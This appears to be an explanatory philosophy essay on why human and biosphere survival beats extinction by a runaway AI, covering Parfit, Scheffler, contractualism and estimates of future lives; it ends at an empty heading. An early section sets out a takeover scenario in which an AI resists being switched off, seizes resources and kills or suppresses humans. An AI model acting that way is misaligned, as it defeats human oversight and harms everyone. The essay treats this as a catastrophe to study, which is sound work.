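# Why a future in which AI does not destroy humanity and the biosphere is judged better than one in which it does

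## What two futures are being compared?

A runaway AI is an AI system, or a group of them, that humans can no longer stop or correct and that pursues goals they did not choose. Some researchers fear that such a system would kill every human, and perhaps most other living things. Almost everyone who considers this prospect judges it terrible. People agree much less about why, or about how much worse it would be than other catastrophes.

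*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives a standard account of how AI could destroy humanity. Engineers build an AI about as capable as a human being. It designs better versions of itself, and these soon surpass humans at almost every intellectual task. Whatever the resulting system's goal, more resources would help it achieve that goal, and being switched off would stop it. So it gathers resources and removes threats to its survival, and in doing so kills humans or permanently suppresses them. The goal can be trivial, such as making as many paperclips as possible, an example the paper takes from Nick Bostrom. Other species could also die, for instance if the machines take over the land and energy that ecosystems depend on. People disagree about how likely this is, but one can ask how bad it would be without settling that.

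A catastrophe of this kind could end in several ways, and an argument that works for one ending may fail for another. The letters in the table are labels made up for this reference, and philosophers do not use them.

| Outcome | Humans | Other life on Earth | The machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | survive | survives | of any kind, or none |
| B | die out | survives | of any kind |
| C | die out | dies out | feel nothing |
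| D | die out | dies out | have experiences that matter morally |

The main comparison is between A and outcomes C and D. Outcome B helps to separate the losses. The loss from A to B mostly concerns humans, and the further loss from B to C concerns the rest of life, at least if the machines in B feel nothing either. Some other catastrophes would also end in B. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that an engineered pandemic could wipe out humans but would probably spare distantly related animals, because pathogens pass less easily between genetically distant species. He asks about human extinction and considers the extinction of all sentient life only where the two would happen together, so an argument about human extinction in his sense needs a further step to apply to C or D.

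The table leaves out the case in which civilisation collapses but a few people survive. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. Humans have not died out, and someone who judges outcomes by total well-being would call this better than extinction if the survivors' lives are good on balance. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would instead ask what the point was. She notes that Bostrom would call a future in which a small population survives in misery an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. The case is very different if a larger group survives and could recover, and Derek Parfit's well-known comparison between the death of nearly everyone and the death of everyone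 depends on that difference.

### What "better" means

Calling A better than C ranks two outcomes. Philosophers call a theory that produces such rankings an axiology, and distinguish it from a theory of what people are obliged or permitted to do. Suppose an engineer can stop a runaway AI only by killing an innocent colleague. On nearly any axiology, the world in which she stops it is better than the world in which everyone dies, colleague included. People who agree on this ranking can still disagree about whether she may kill him. Mogensen assumes that the ranking has some bearing on what people ought to do, and leaves open what else matters. Greaves and MacAskill also separate rankings from obligations. They defend a claim about which effects matter most to the value of our options, then argue separately for a matching claim about what we ought to do.

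We can also judge one outcome worse than another without blaming anyone. If an asteroid killed everyone, nobody would have done wrong, but the outcome could be as bad as if a careless company had caused it.

Mogensen compares possible worlds, which are, very roughly, complete histories of everything. He considers only histories that share the actual past and then diverge, with humans dying out by some date in one and living on in the other. Arthur Schopenhauer wrote that it would have been better if the sun had produced as little life on the earth as on the moon. Even if he was right, that would not settle which history is better, because both share the same past. A person could regret that life ever began and still think that things will go well enough from now on.

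The ranking also covers nonhumans, because Mogensen includes every being with moral status, meaning every being whose interests count morally in their own right. Many philosophers think that a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient, or capable of experiences that feel good or bad. Others would include beings that are conscious without feeling anything good or bad, or that have preferences without being conscious. A minority would include organisms with no mental life, such as plants. If sentience is necessary for moral status, outcome C in the table leaves nobody on Earth to whom anything could matter, even if the machines are still active.

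### Going extinct and being extinct

"Extinction" can mean the process in which the last humans die (going extinct) or the state that follows, in which there are no humans (being extinct). The difference is like that between dying and being dead. Someone can dread a painful death without minding no longer existing, or can mind both. The process might take a week, but the state would almost certainly be permanent because, as Greaves and MacAskill remark, the chance of humans evolving again is minuscule.

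Philosophers' views on the lasting absence of humans after extinction fall into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process of going extinct. Billions of people dying early and in terror would be terrible, but the absence of humans afterwards would not make it worse. On further-loss views, that absence is also bad, and perhaps far worse than the dying. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better than continued human existence.

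These views disagree about peaceful extinction. Suppose everybody freely decides to have no children, and the species dies out over the next 120 years or so, with nobody dying early and nobody minding. Someone with an equivalence view finds nothing to regret, and a pro-extinctionist may be pleased, but someone with a further-loss view still sees a great loss. Mogensen mentions two accounts of that loss. Some people have in mind the enormous number of flourishing lives that will never be lived, while others think that humanity is itself valuable and ought to last.

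The families agree on more than one would expect about a runaway AI. Almost all pro-extinctionists think that mass killing is horrible, and an equivalence theorist can regard the death of all humans as the worst disaster possible, since no disaster could kill more people. They disagree about what follows the last death. Someone who is horrified by the scenario therefore doesn't necessarily care about future generations. They may care only about the eight billion people now alive, and that may well be enough to make them want to prevent it.

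Some of the reasons for welcoming human absence also do not apply to a catastrophe that destroys the rest of life. Mogensen cites Paul Taylor, who held that all living things have moral status and remarked in passing that the rest of the living world would most likely greet our departure with a hearty "Good riddance!" That is a reason to see something good in B, but not in C or D, where no living world remains to benefit. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life. The outcome of C meets that standard, but the outcome of D does not, because the machines are conscious.

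### Who counts as humanity

People who say that "humanity" must not die out may mean different things by it. In the everyday sense, which Finneron-Burns takes from the dictionary, humanity is all living human beings, and it ends when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological.

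These definitions differ on whether humanity survives a runaway AI. An AI that kills every human is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, so if a machine can count as life, humanity in Bostrom's sense survives, even in outcome C, where nothing feels anything. Under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, humanity's survival depends on whether the machines have moral status comparable to ours and whether they are our descendants. Greaves and MacAskill discuss AI takeover among futures without extinction because the machines might spread through space and become extremely numerous.

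| Meaning of "humanity" | Has it ended if a few people survive but cannot rebuild? | In outcome C? | In outcome D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom | No | No, if machines count as life | No, if machines count as life |
| Greaves and MacAskill | No | Yes, if moral status requires feeling | Not if the machines are descendants with status comparable to ours |
| Finneron-Burns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

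Despite their wide definitions, Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill all take runaway AI seriously. Bostrom's notion of existential risk covers both the end of intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential, so he can condemn outcome C without calling it extinction. Greaves and MacAskill explicitly allow that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction or worse. Still, the definitions leave room for the view that replacing humanity with the right sort of machine successor would be no loss. Someone who wants human beings to survive is unlikely to accept that as a way of saving humanity.

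Finneron-Burns rejects the wide definitions, but she does not think that the species by itself is what people value. She imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would live on without science, art or complex language, and she doubts that humanity would have survived in any sense worth caring about. Her own definition therefore combines human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity ends if machines replace us, even if they do everything that humans can do. She concedes that anyone who holds this view must explain why bodies should matter. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she suggests that it may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos who writes the music or makes the discoveries, but that it can matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. This is an intelligible reason for a human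 being to have, but it fits awkwardly into the ranking Mogensen is after, which compares outcomes from no particular point of view.

Her definition also has the odd consequence that if every human being led a wretched life under a world tyranny, humanity would already have ended, even with billions of people still alive. Finneron-Burns accepts this. It seems cleaner to let "human extinction" mean the end of *Homo sapiens*, and then to ask what was valuable about the species and whether anything else could carry that value on.

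Mogensen thinks the right definition depends on why one cares. Those who want to conserve something valuable that already exists will look for physical and mental likeness to present people. Others care about which values will govern the future, and could accept very strange descendants if the changes leading to them happened for good reasons. An AI that seized power in pursuit of goals nobody chose would presumably fail both tests. Mogensen adds that the definitions seldom give different answers for the near future, when any humans there are will be *Homo sapiens*. Runaway AI is an exception, since it could replace us with machines without a long period of evolution.

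### What is the alternative?

To judge extinction worse, we need an alternative to compare it with, and the obvious way of choosing one fails. Mogensen approaches the problem through the death of a single person. On the most widely accepted account, dying at a given moment harms a woman to the extent that her life would have gone better had she not died then. Suppose she steps absent-mindedly off the kerb and a bus kills her. In the smallest change to the story that prevents her death at that moment, the bus still hits her, but she survives with dreadful injuries and dies a few weeks later. If we compare her death in the street with living those extra weeks, we must conclude that it barely harmed her, which nobody believes.

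The same mistake can be made about extinction, on a larger scale. Suppose a runaway AI kills the last human on a Tuesday. If that person had survived Tuesday, the AI would probably have killed them on Wednesday, and one more day of hiding is not worth much. One could repeat this reasoning for any date and any cause, and conclude that extinction is never a tragedy.

Mogensen's solution comes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. To judge how bad the woman's death was, we should imagine that the whole event that caused it never happened, not that she narrowly survived it. We keep as much of her life up to that point as we can. No bus comes, so she crosses the road and lives the decades that a young person could expect. In the case of a runaway AI, history up to the catastrophe stays the same, but no AI escapes control.

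How much to remove when imagining the alternative is not always clear. If someone dies of an illness that has weakened her for years, removing the illness would mean rewriting much of her life. Mogensen sees a parallel in climate change, where imagining a world that had never warmed would change too much of actual history. AI is probably more like the illness than like a fatal bus accident. People already build and use AI systems, and these systems might have reshaped the economy by the time one of them got out of control. The sensible alternative is presumably a world that still has AI, under human control, though it is hard to say exactly how much of the technology should remain.

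McMahan's method removes the cause of the catastrophe, so it also excludes futures in which the same AI wrecks civilisation but leaves a few survivors. Outcome A is therefore a future without this catastrophe, and the world with a few survivors has to be compared separately.

A date has to come in as well, because no one supposes that humans will last for ever. Mogensen picks a time *t*, takes human survival up to *t* for granted, and asks how well things can be expected to go from there. An early *t* is compatible with a very long future. If *V* stands for the value of a whole history, the simplest version of the comparison is between two averages, each weighted by probability:

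E[*V* | humans survive beyond *t*]  and  E[*V* | humans die out at or before *t*]

The first average covers very different futures. Some are splendid, but in others, as Greaves and MacAskill describe, a dictator uses advanced AI to crush every rival and then hands power to a machine that will enforce his ideology indefinitely. Humans survive in that world too, so it belongs under outcome A. Mogensen says the comparison needs some way to value such a gamble, but he does not insist on a probability-weighted average.

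## How bad would the destruction be for the people alive when it happens?

If a runaway AI destroyed humanity today, it would kill more than eight billion people. Many might die slowly and in terror, but a capable enough system might also kill everyone at once, without warning. We start with the sudden case because it involves no fear or pain. If even that death is bad for the people who die, then fear and pain would make the catastrophe worse, but we can explain why it is bad without them.

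### Why a painless death is a harm

The usual explanation is that death is bad for people because of the life it takes away from them. Mogensen relied on this explanation, called the deprivation account, in the case of the woman and the bus. Handfield adds in *A good exit* that her death is bad for her only if her further life would have held enough good and not too much suffering. Some deaths are therefore much worse than others. A man of ninety-five in the last week of a painful illness may lose nothing by dying a few days sooner, while a girl of six loses nearly her whole life.

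Everyone now alive will eventually die whatever AI does, so the catastrophe would take away the years they would otherwise have lived. If those years averaged forty per person, eight billion deaths would mean 320 billion years of life lost.

Death could be bad for people even though they don't experience being dead, because people can lose out without ever noticing. Suppose a letter offering a woman the job she has always wanted gets lost in the post. She never hears of it, but her life still goes worse than it would have. The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because it has not yet come while we exist, and once it has come we no longer exist, so there is never anyone for it to be bad for. Handfield suspects Epicurus was impressed by the fact that nobody is around to experience being dead, but denies that it follows that death does no harm.

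An Epicurean can answer that this woman still exists after the loss and lives the poorer life, whereas the dead live no life. This part of the argument is harder to answer, but it assumes that a harm has to occur at some moment after the event that caused it. The deprivation account compares two whole lives, one in which the woman dies at thirty and one in which she dies at eighty. Both lives are hers, and the shorter one contains less of what makes a life good. Anyone who still sides with Epicurus must also accept that painlessly killing a sleeping stranger does the stranger no harm, which very few people can believe.

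The disagreement matters most if runaway AI kills everyone instantly and painlessly. A consistent Epicurean would then have to say that this was bad for none of the eight billion people. If people die in pain or see it coming, Epicureans can condemn it too.

### The view that nothing else is lost

Some philosophers think extinction would be wrong only because of the harm to people alive when it happens. Finneron-Burns (2017) argues for this in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, using T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism. It holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject as a general rule for how people behave. To test an act, we ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it.

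Scanlon limits what can count as an objection to a principle. One of his limits, which Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) call the Impersonalist Restriction in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, is that "impersonal values are not themselves grounds for reasonable rejection". A woman can reject a principle because of what it would do to her, but not merely because the world would contain less beauty if people followed it.

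Finneron-Burns applies this test to four reasons for thinking extinction wrong. The first is that it would prevent millions of people from being born, but a principle cannot make people who never exist worse off, so nobody can bring this complaint. The second is that it would end rational life and civilisation, but this is a loss of impersonal value, which Scanlon's restriction excludes. The third is that it would cause existing people pain or death, and the fourth is that it would cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only these last two, because living people can raise them on their own behalf. So if humanity died out without harming any living person against their will, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it, and the extinction would not be wrong.

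Beard and Kaczmarek dispute the step about people who never exist, on which the argument mostly depends. They think nothing in contractualism itself rules out a claim to be brought into existence.

Contractualism is a theory of which acts are wrong and does not rank outcomes. It is unclear whether its principles could bind a machine, so it applies more naturally to the people who build one. Each of eight billion people could object to a principle that let a company take a serious risk of killing them, without mentioning anyone else's death or the people who would never be born.

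The philosopher Émile Torres makes the corresponding claim about outcomes by defending an equivalence view, on which only the suffering and early deaths count. "Extinction" is then just a word for the highest possible death toll, and ordinary moral concepts are enough to explain why it is terrible. Torres thinks people fail to feel how bad it is because large numbers leave them numb, and suggests thinking of a million deaths as a hundred thousand deaths, plus another hundred thousand, and so on ten times over. For eight billion deaths, one would have to repeat "a hundred thousand deaths" eighty thousand times, which would take nearly two days at two seconds each.

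One test for both versions is a case in which humanity dies out peacefully because everyone freely chooses not to have children. In Torres's variant, an AI persuades everyone to make that choice with good arguments. Torres finds nothing bad in that, and Finneron-Burns's argument implies that nobody has acted wrongly. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". They disagree about whether extinction can be a loss if nobody is left to experience it, and the case alone won't settle that.

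Extinction is also hard to make both voluntary and harmless. If the AI deceives people, their choice isn't free. If ninety-nine people in a hundred gladly have no children and the hundredth despairs as her world ends, she has a complaint of the kind Finneron-Burns allows, although it would probably not outweigh everyone else's objection to being forced to have children. The last people would also grow old with nobody to look after them. A real voluntary extinction could therefore be quite bad even on Torres's view.

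Handfield applies the view to a violent extinction, in which runaway climate change ends the species through famine and war. We have every reason to spare people that horror, but we would have the same reason if a thousand more generations were going to follow them. The horror therefore does not by itself give us a reason to prolong the species.

### Why the last generation may suffer more

In bad times, people comfort each other by saying that it is not the end of the world. Torres points out that they could not do this if everyone knew the world was ending. Victims of an earthquake can hope that their children will survive or that others will rebuild the town, but the last generation could hope for neither. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, a pandemic leaves the narrator alone on earth, and loneliness is a large part of his misery. Even Benatar, who considers every birth a harm, allows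 that the final generation's lives might be bad enough to justify creating some new people so that humanity winds down in stages.

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, examines how knowing about the coming destruction would affect people. He uses "the afterlife" in a nonreligious sense, to mean that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks readers to suppose they will live to a normal age but know that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die.

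Scheffler thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent to the asteroid because they would be dead by then, and few would start adding up the joys and miseries it would end. He expects most people to feel deep dismay, partly because the people they love would die suddenly and too soon. He sets that reason aside at first, because it is strong enough to obscure any others, and looks at what people would do with the years they had left.

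A cancer researcher would lose motivation because a cure may be decades away, so probably nobody would find it in time, and even a cure found tomorrow would help patients only briefly. Much political activism would lose its point in the same way, as would many efforts to build infrastructure or protect the environment. Fewer people would want children if those children had to die within thirty days of their parents. Scheffler is less sure about novelists and historians, who write for readers and would soon have none. Projects aimed at comfort and pleasure would probably suffer least. Yet the thought of our own deaths doesn't have this effect, since people cheerfully work on cures they don't expect to live to see.

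Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* to set aside the effect of grief for loved ones. In the novel, set in 2021, humans have become infertile and no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Infertility does not shorten anyone's life, but nobody will be left once the people now alive have died. Suicides increase, and many other people become listless and depressed. They lose interest even in sex, and the British government opens pornography shops to maintain desire in case fertility returns.

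Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring about them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture. From it he concludes that, in certain respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will die before very long, yet world leaders don't treat this as an emergency.

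Scheffler considers two simpler explanations. One is shock, since James's characters grew up expecting humanity to go on, whereas we have always known that we will die. He doubts that people who had known from childhood that they were the last generation would feel any better, and thinks they might just lack confidence in their activities from the start. The other is the selfish fear of growing old with no one left to produce food or nurse the sick. He grants that this is part of the explanation. But even if robots could keep the last people comfortable, he finds it incredible that they would face the end as calmly as people now face their own deaths.

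Some things would still matter. People in severe pain would want relief as much as ever. Friendship might matter even more, although friends usually have interests outside the friendship, and those interests might fade.

### Would people really lose heart?

Scheffler admits that all this is speculation about how people would feel in circumstances nobody has faced. Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf, who commented on his lectures, doubt that artists and thinkers would lose heart as he expects. Frankfurt argues that whatever we value for its own sake would keep its value for us. Painting a marvellous picture or writing a string quartet could be enormously satisfying even if there would soon be nobody left to admire it.

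*Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, by Altshuler, defends Scheffler by imagining Frankfurt on a desert island with a quill and a scroll. The sea will submerge the island shortly after his death, before any explorer can find it. Altshuler suspects that most people in Frankfurt's place would not write replies to Scheffler, even if they still thought philosophy worthwhile. But the island has no living readers either, as Altshuler concedes, so the example can't show by itself that future readers matter. People in an infertile world would still have one another, and after the first shock they might find plenty of purpose in looking after each other.

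Altshuler accepts the afterlife conjecture but rejects Scheffler's inference that we care more about future strangers than about ourselves. We choose our projects knowing that we will die, so it is no surprise that our mortality doesn't spoil them. A fair comparison would involve immortals who suddenly discovered that they were mortal, and their plans might well collapse. Ordinary people who learn that they will die soon often find their plans ruined too. This objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine the prediction that news of humanity's end would make life worse for those who heard it.

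Niko Kolodny, who edited the lectures for publication, also questions Scheffler's views on our own deaths. Scheffler thinks that nothing would matter to us in a life without end, and that we fear death partly because it extinguishes us, not only because it takes away future goods. According to 2014 reading notes on Kolodny's chapter *That I Should Die and Others Live*, he sees a difficulty in holding both views, because people would then fear something whose alternative had no value for them. He argues that the fear of being extinguished cannot be self-interested in the way the fear of losing future goods is. According to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* (2015), he also replies that even immortals would face deadlines, which weakens the case for thinking their lives empty. Whoever is right about immortality, a runaway AI would take ordinary decades of life from its victims, and those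 are plainly worth having.

Timmerman raises a different challenge in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* by asking how people ought to react to learning that humanity will die out. He imagines an artist, Alice, carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the guests may not photograph it or talk about it afterwards. Halfway through, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much, so Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to consider her work less worthwhile. He argues that most people's projects are likewise meant for people who already exist, and that someone whose work depends on future generations, such as a cancer researcher, could find something else meaningful to do. The lack of future generations therefore need not make most people's lives worse overall, though they may still have reason to lament it.

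His conclusion covers only people who live out their natural lives, and he assumes that society holds together. He agrees that people would suffer badly if almost everyone stopped working and the economy collapsed, but he sets this aside as philosophically uninteresting. Yet such a collapse is one of the main things to worry about when judging how bad an actual catastrophe would be.

### If the end comes without warning

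A runaway AI might give no warning, in which case nobody would have time to become discouraged. The cancer researcher would go to bed pleased with the week's results and die in her sleep. Scheffler distinguishes two claims that bear on whether she would lose anything besides her remaining years. The first is that many things matter to us only while we are confident that others will live on. The second is that these things are valuable only if others actually do live on.

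Scheffler tests the second claim by supposing that people in the infertile world could take a pill that made them believe, falsely, that humanity would continue. Their work would seem important to them again, but most of us would think they were making a mistake. If so, our researcher's last years were worth less than she believed, even though she never found out. Scheffler says that his conjecture only indirectly supports the idea that we tacitly think this way, and that we might be wrong to do so. He finds the second claim plausible for cancer research and is unsure about intellectual work. A sudden end would therefore thwart some projects as well as cut lives short, but it would not cause the despair in James's novel.

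A slow takeover that people saw coming could add a great deal of despair. This harm depends on what people believe, so they would also suffer it if they wrongly expected an AI to kill them within ten years. Handfield thinks the last generation's loss of value is the strongest reason to prolong the species. He considers James Lenman's objection that some generation has to be the last, so delay only passes the misfortune on. He replies that delay benefits the people who would otherwise have been last, and that their successors are no worse off because they would not have existed without it. Humanity must end some day, but the last people need not be killed by an AI.

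The case against the killing itself does not depend on people who have not yet been born. If humans survive, most of the eight billion keep decades they would otherwise have lost. For some people those decades would hold more bad than good, and survival under a sufficiently cruel tyranny could make that true of nearly everyone. Unless survival is that bad, a violent end is far worse, even if nothing that happens after the last death matters. It makes no difference to the victims whether the machines left behind feel anything. If each death is bad only for what it takes from the person who dies, being the last to die does not make a death worse.

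## Is the death of everyone much worse than the death of almost everyone?

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a catastrophe that kills everyone would be enormously worse than one that leaves a few survivors. If each death is bad only for the person who dies, it would be only a little worse. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He expected most people to say that the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the 99% war and extinction, which is worse still. He believed that the second difference is very much greater.

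With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing the rest adds 80 million. For someone who counts only deaths, the step from peace to the 99% war is therefore ninety-nine times as big as the step from that war to extinction. Parfit was thinking about what comes afterwards. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If this possible history were a single day, he wrote, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second (ten thousand years out of a billion comes to 0.86 seconds). After the 99% war, the survivors' descendants could still live through most of that history.

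This assumes that the survivors recover. Eighty million people, roughly the population of Germany, could probably rebuild after a war, given enough time. Runaway AI fits the middle outcome less well, because a system that had killed 99% of humanity would presumably not let the rest rebuild. If it kept them alive but permanently powerless, most of what Parfit cared about would be lost while they were still living.

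Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the sum of happiness to be as large as possible, so they would regret all the happiness that extinction prevents. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods", which Parfit listed as the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. This group would agree because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in future centuries. Parfit's example was moral philosophy without religion, which many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. So someone can share his answer without caring how many people there will be, as long as they have enough time to do better than we have.

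### Adding up well-being

The utilitarian argument for Parfit's answer rests on the total view, which holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, no matter who has it. On this view, a happy life in the year 5000 adds as much to the value of the world as an equally happy life today. If that life never begins, its well-being is missing from the total, even though nobody has died.

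This is why Sidgwick, as a utilitarian, could call a universal refusal to have children the worst crime imaginable. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he considered people who choose celibacy, which is commonly thought acceptable because plenty of others will have children. If everyone chose it, nobody would die early, so the crime must consist entirely in the loss of the happy lives that would have followed. Parfit credits Sidgwick with the same verdict on the destruction of mankind, which would also kill everyone alive.

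A little algebra shows how the total view leads to Parfit's answer. Let *N* be the number of people alive, *r* the well-being that an average one of them still has to come, and *w* the well-being in an average whole life. *F* is the number of people who would be born later if there were no war. Recovery from the 99% war takes time, and while the population is small, fewer people are born. Let *D* be the number of future people lost in this way. If later generations live equally well with or without the war, the two steps cost:

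From peace to the 99% war: 0.99 × *N* × *r* + *D* × *w*

From the 99% war to extinction: 0.01 × *N* × *r* + (*F* − *D*) × *w*

If the eight billion people now alive have half their lives ahead of them on average, the 99% war takes the equivalent of about four billion whole lives. If the population would otherwise have stayed at eight billion, with everyone living to a hundred, 80 million people would have been born each year, so a recovery lasting a thousand years means at most 80 billion fewer lives. The difference between peace and the 99% war is then at most about 84 billion lives. The difference between that war and extinction is larger if humanity would otherwise have lasted more than about two thousand years after the war.

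So the total view yields Parfit's ranking of the two steps on quite modest assumptions about the future. His stronger claim, that the step to extinction is *very much* bigger, requires a longer future. It also requires future lives to be good on average, because if they were bad on average, they would lower the total, and extinction would be an improvement.

Parfit himself did not accept the total view. It implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a world of people with excellent lives is worse than a world with enough people whose lives are barely worth living. He admitted that he had not found a theory that both avoided this conclusion and solved the other problems he raised about future people. Many philosophers also deny that it is a loss if a happy person never comes to exist. Assuming for now that such lives count, the next question is how many there might be.

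### How many people could there be?

A year before Parfit's book came out, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated the size of the loss in a *Foreign Affairs* article about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke and dust from burning cities could darken and freeze the planet. Until then, several hundred million deaths had seemed a reasonable upper limit for a nuclear war. Nuclear winter made it seem possible that everyone would die, which some people argued was only about ten times worse. Sagan (1983) replied that they had left out all the people who would never be born.

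Sagan assumed that the population stays constant, that people live for about a hundred years, and that humanity lasts for about ten million years, a typical span for a successful species. Ten million years contain 100,000 such lifetimes, and with about five billion people in each, that makes 500 trillion people. By this estimate, extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills 500 million. With today's population, the total would be 800 trillion. If we replace *F* in the algebra above with Sagan's 500 trillion and keep the thousand-year recovery, the step to extinction is about six thousand times as big as the step from peace.

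Sagan also mentioned losses that this number leaves out: culture and science, the planet's evolutionary history, and the significance of the lives of our ancestors, who had contributed to their descendants' future.

Later estimates vary by more than forty orders of magnitude, mostly because of different assumptions about where people will live and what they will be made of. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, starts by assuming that humans never leave the Earth. He takes eleven billion lives per century from the United Nations' population forecast for 2100 and expects humanity to last about a million years. If natural disasters were the only threat, we would probably survive at least another 87,000 years, and mammal species typically last between one and ten million years. These assumptions give a little over 100 trillion future lives, about a thousand times the number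 of people who have ever lived. The total is lower than Sagan's because Newberry assumes humanity will last a tenth as long.

In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom also counts only lives on Earth, but he assumes a billion people at a time for the billion years that Parfit mentioned. That gives ten million centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10¹⁶ lives, twenty times Sagan's number.

Far more people could live in the future if humanity leaves the planet. In Newberry's second scenario, humanity settles the Solar System until it runs out of energy. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much power as life on Earth uses, so it could support about two billion times as many people, or 20 quintillion (2 × 10¹⁹). Newberry thinks a civilisation that depends on the Sun could last between a million years and five billion, which is how long the Sun will go on shining much as it does now. He takes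 the midpoint, about 2.5 billion years. Multiplying 20 quintillion lives per century by 25 million centuries gives 5 × 10²⁶, which he rounds up to 10²⁷. Someone who gives this scenario only a one in a million chance must still expect 10²¹ lives from it, two million times as many as Sagan imagined.

Settling other stars would give humanity more room and more time. In *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom supposes that one star in ten has a planet that people could live on or make habitable, and that each of these planets is home to a billion people for a billion years. Each planet then contributes 10¹⁶ lives, as many as the Earth does in his cautious estimate. Ships travelling at close to the speed of light could reach about 10²⁰ stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range, which gives a total of about 10³⁵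 lives.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that people need planets to live on. They could live in O'Neill cylinders, which are huge rotating habitats in space, or they could be digital minds, running on computers instead of brains. The computers could draw their power from Dyson spheres, which are swarms of solar collectors that surround a star and capture most of its light. A digital mind could need far less energy than a human body, and Bostrom estimates that at least 10⁵⁸ lives would be possible.

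| Estimate | Assumptions | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Newberry, Earth only | 11 billion lives a century for a million years | 10¹⁴ |
| Sagan | Constant population for ten million years | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, Earth only | A billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Newberry, Solar System | As many people as the Sun's energy can support, for 2.5 billion years | 10²⁷ |
| Newberry, all scenarios together | Average weighted by probability, including other stars and digital people | 10³⁰ |
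| Bostrom, biological people | A tenth of the stars within reach, each with a billion people for a billion years | 10³⁵ |
| Bostrom, digital people | Minds running on computers powered by stars | 10⁵⁸ |

Assuming that people settle other star systems multiplies Bostrom's estimate by 10¹⁹, and assuming that minds run on computers instead of in bodies multiplies it by another 10²³. Both assumptions are speculative, since nobody has settled another planet or knows whether a digital mind would feel anything. If it would not, nothing would matter to the minds counted in the last row of the table.

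Bostrom estimates how many lives there could be, whereas Newberry estimates how many we should expect. Newberry therefore weights each scenario by its probability, and he lets readers enter their own probabilities. He calls his overall figure of 10³⁰ speculative and has more confidence in his estimate of 100 trillion lives for an Earth-bound future, which is large enough to support Parfit's answer.

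### One percentage point

These numbers also affect how much it is worth to make extinction slightly less likely. Economists and philosophers usually calculate this using expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9%. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, this saves one hundredth of them, or 80 million lives, in expectation. On Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future lives, it also saves five trillion of those. The 80 million are people who already exist, while the five trillion would never exist if humanity died out. On the total view this difference doesn't matter, and the people now alive make up less than 0.002% of what is at stake.

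Bostrom concluded from his estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The philosopher David Thorstad opened a critical series with this passage. His *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* sets out to identify ways people have inflated the value of reducing such risks.

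Estimates of the number of future people are too large if they ignore the risk that humanity survives this century but dies out in a later one. Newberry reports that most estimates of the risk of extinction over the next hundred years lie between 1% and 20%. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity could expect to last about a hundred more centuries, which would mean 800 billion future people at eight billion births per century. At a constant 20%, it could expect only about five centuries and 40 billion people. For humanity to expect to last Sagan's ten million years, the risk would have to fall to about one in 100,000 per century.

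Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point would then add eight billion future lives in expectation if later centuries carried a 1% risk, and 400 million if they carried a 20% risk. Both are still more than the 80 million living people it would save in expectation, but the ratio falls from 62,500 to 100 in the first case and to 5 in the second.

Newberry answers that the uncertainty is lopsided. An early catastrophe can deprive us of at most the million years he already expects, but if humanity learns to protect itself, it might last for hundreds of millions of years, and even a small chance of that raises the average. A one in a hundred chance of Sagan's future is worth five trillion lives. The arithmetic is correct, but it means that nearly all of the expected value comes from futures in which we become extraordinarily safe, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the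 chance of that is one in ten or one in a million.

### What ordinary people answer

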